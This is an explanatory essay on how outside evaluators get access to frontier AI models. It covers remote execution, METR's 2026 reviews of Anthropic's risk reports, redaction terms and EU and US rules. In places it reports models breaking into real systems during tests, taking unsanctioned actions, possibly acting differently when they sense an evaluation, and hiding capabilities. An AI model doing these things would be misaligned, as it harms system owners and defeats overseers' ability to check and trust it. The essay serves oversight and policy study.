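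Evaluators can do a lot without holding the weights, or even a powerful key. In remote execution, they send the experiment to the model:

1. The evaluator writes code for a test, such as copying an internal value from a high-income application into a low-income one.
2. The provider checks that the code does not export the weights.
3. The provider's computers run the code on the model.
4. The evaluator receives only the agreed results, such as whether each decision changed.

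A test on 50 applications returns 50 yes-or-no answers, or 50 bits. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so nobody could copy the model from such results. Raw activations and log-probabilities reveal more, but a provider can keep them inside the secure environment and let the evaluator's code analyse them there.

The arrangement protects the provider better than the evaluator. Because the provider runs the code, it sees every question the evaluator asks and could return false results if it were dishonest. Secure enclaves, such as the sealed areas on Nvidia's chips, could reduce both problems. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools in general need to become more efficient at large computations.

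Remote execution also doesn't protect what an evaluator learns by talking to staff or reading documents. Other industries handle this with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and supervised rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards like these can probably reduce the risks enough, and the 50-bit example suggests they are right about weights and activations. Trade secrets are harder to protect because an evaluator may need to publish the secret to justify the conclusion.

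### What evaluators get in practice

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 is unusually well documented, and its access changed a great deal within a few months.

| Work | What METR received | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5, June | API access and a little information from Anthropic | Not stated in METR's summary |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | API access with visible reasoning for 10 working days, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit |
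| Review of the misalignment section of the August risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, August to October | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics and interviews | Could redact non-public information; did so heavily |
| Embedded team, announced in October | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | Can redact certain categories; no veto |

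Testing through an API did not fully settle even a question about a model's abilities. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5* (METR, 2026) reports that the model did too well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks for them to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

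In *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1*, METR (2026) used that kind of information, namely the benchmark scores, questionnaire and interview, as its primary evidence and its own tests as a supplement. This is sensible when an evaluator has ten days, but it means the evaluator is largely assessing the developer's account of the model. The visible reasoning METR received was more than ordinary customers get and would have been enough for hint tests. As METR and later commentators describe it, none of the work in the first four rows involved reading or changing activations.

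Governments can get other kinds of access. Anthropic let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards on its generally released models. In August 2026, the institute published its own account of the model's unsanctioned actions, before Anthropic had finished assessing them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents inside those companies. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

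Preparing for an outside review can uncover a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An API customer could not have discovered any of this, because the evidence was in the company's records, not in the model's answers.

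### METR's review of the August risk report

The review of the misalignment section is the clearest example of an evaluator trying to support a claim like the fourth statement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models' misalignment was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't say flatly that the models have no hidden aims. One of its eight main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which means roughly that the models probably don't have a serious and widespread tendency to cause harm that Anthropic has missed. The argument for this claim has four parts:

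- Anthropic's experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment make it somewhat unlikely.
- The training processes behind these particular models were somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's alignment tests make it unlikely.

An API customer could repeat some of the alignment tests but could not check the claims about training. Even full access to the model would not settle the report's claims about safeguards, such as monitoring the models' work inside the company, because those claims are about the company.

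Several modest reasons can together support a strong conclusion, but only if no single cause would defeat them all. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model half the time. If their failures are independent, both will miss it a quarter of the time. But if the same cause defeats both, they will miss it half the time, and the second check adds nothing. Evaluation awareness could be such a cause. Anthropic lists it among the report's limitations and says it may be more prevalent than the company believes.

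Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part of the review but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

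Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk as of July 2026 was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, not on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

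The evaluators were therefore willing to sign a statement like "these models probably can't cause a catastrophe", but not "these models don't want to". The first is easier to support because capabilities show up in behaviour, although a model can hide them. It goes out of date with each more capable model, however, and this is already a problem. In METR's June test, Mythos 5, one of the models in the risk report, did so well that METR's tasks could not set an upper limit on its research abilities.

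The doubt about Anthropic's methods is the more serious one for anyone who wants a certificate. A method that would give a low risk estimate whether the true risk was low or high provides no evidence about the risk. More access would help only if it led to a method that gives different results in the two cases. The audits of models with planted behaviours suggest that methods using activations sometimes do this and sometimes don't.

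METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in the spring, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. An evaluator can accept a developer's conclusion but reject the argument for it, so "METR agreed with Anthropic" is a poor summary of either review.

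### More access, less to publish

On 15 October 2026, five days before METR published the misalignment review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, quotes the terms, under which Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

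In METR's next major publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises METR's findings. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report said that exceeding that factor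 seemed plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Someone who read only the public version could not have known how close the figure was to 2.

METR had extensive information about the unreleased models but could not run them, so this assessment doesn't fit any of Charnock and colleagues' three levels. Their separation of model access, information and time describes the assessment much better.

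With the same access, METR also wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR saw only one document for its misalignment review, which it published without redactions. For the research assessment, it saw far more but could show readers less. The conclusions of that assessment are probably better founded, but outsiders have to take more of them on trust. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

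Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that for now evaluators should investigate the important questions as scientists would and publish as much of the evidence as they can, rather than aim to verify companies' claims. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. If evaluators published their evidence, other companies could copy what works, outside scientists could join the discussion, and everyone could judge how well the evaluators did.

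Other critics doubt that METR is independent enough to judge Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accountancy, where someone who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

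METR has criticised Anthropic in print, which is some evidence against the charge of bias. This evidence is weaker for the misalignment review, because when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows. The October 2026 terms, which came a month after Gyges's essay, remove the veto. The point about authority still applies, because Anthropic offered the access voluntarily.

### What the law requires

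The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or by other means. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

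The Code treats a company's own evaluators differently from outsiders. According to Apollo Research, in-house evaluators should have "adequate access" under Appendix 3.4, including the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits (the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities). Appendix 3.5 also requires companies to have independent external evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists exemptions for companies that can show either that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that they were unable to appoint a qualified evaluator.

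The standard for outside evaluators is "appropriate" access. According to Charnock and colleagues, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the Code does not define any of these. They match best practice to their AL1, which is black-box access with minimal information. On that reading, a company could comply while giving its own staff access to gradients and outsiders an API. The outsiders could then sign the surname statement but not the one about an internal value. Apollo Research and AVERI want official guidance to define state-of-the-art access more generously.

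The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. The Commission can ask a company for information or for access to a model, and can order a recall. If it considers an outside evaluator's access too limited, it could therefore seek its own.

American state law relies more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that none were involved. New York's RAISE Act also centres on published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to activations or weights. Apollo Research warns that evaluation awareness could undermine the assessments that such laws depend on. It suggests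 that the federal government could also set standards for the AI it buys, through the evaluation frameworks in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act.

Companies have made voluntary promises too. Anthropic says that it and the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Congress is considering several proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place. By contrast, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden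 much state law. The SAFE AI Act would give the most access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, much like METR's embedded team, except that the companies could not ask them to leave.
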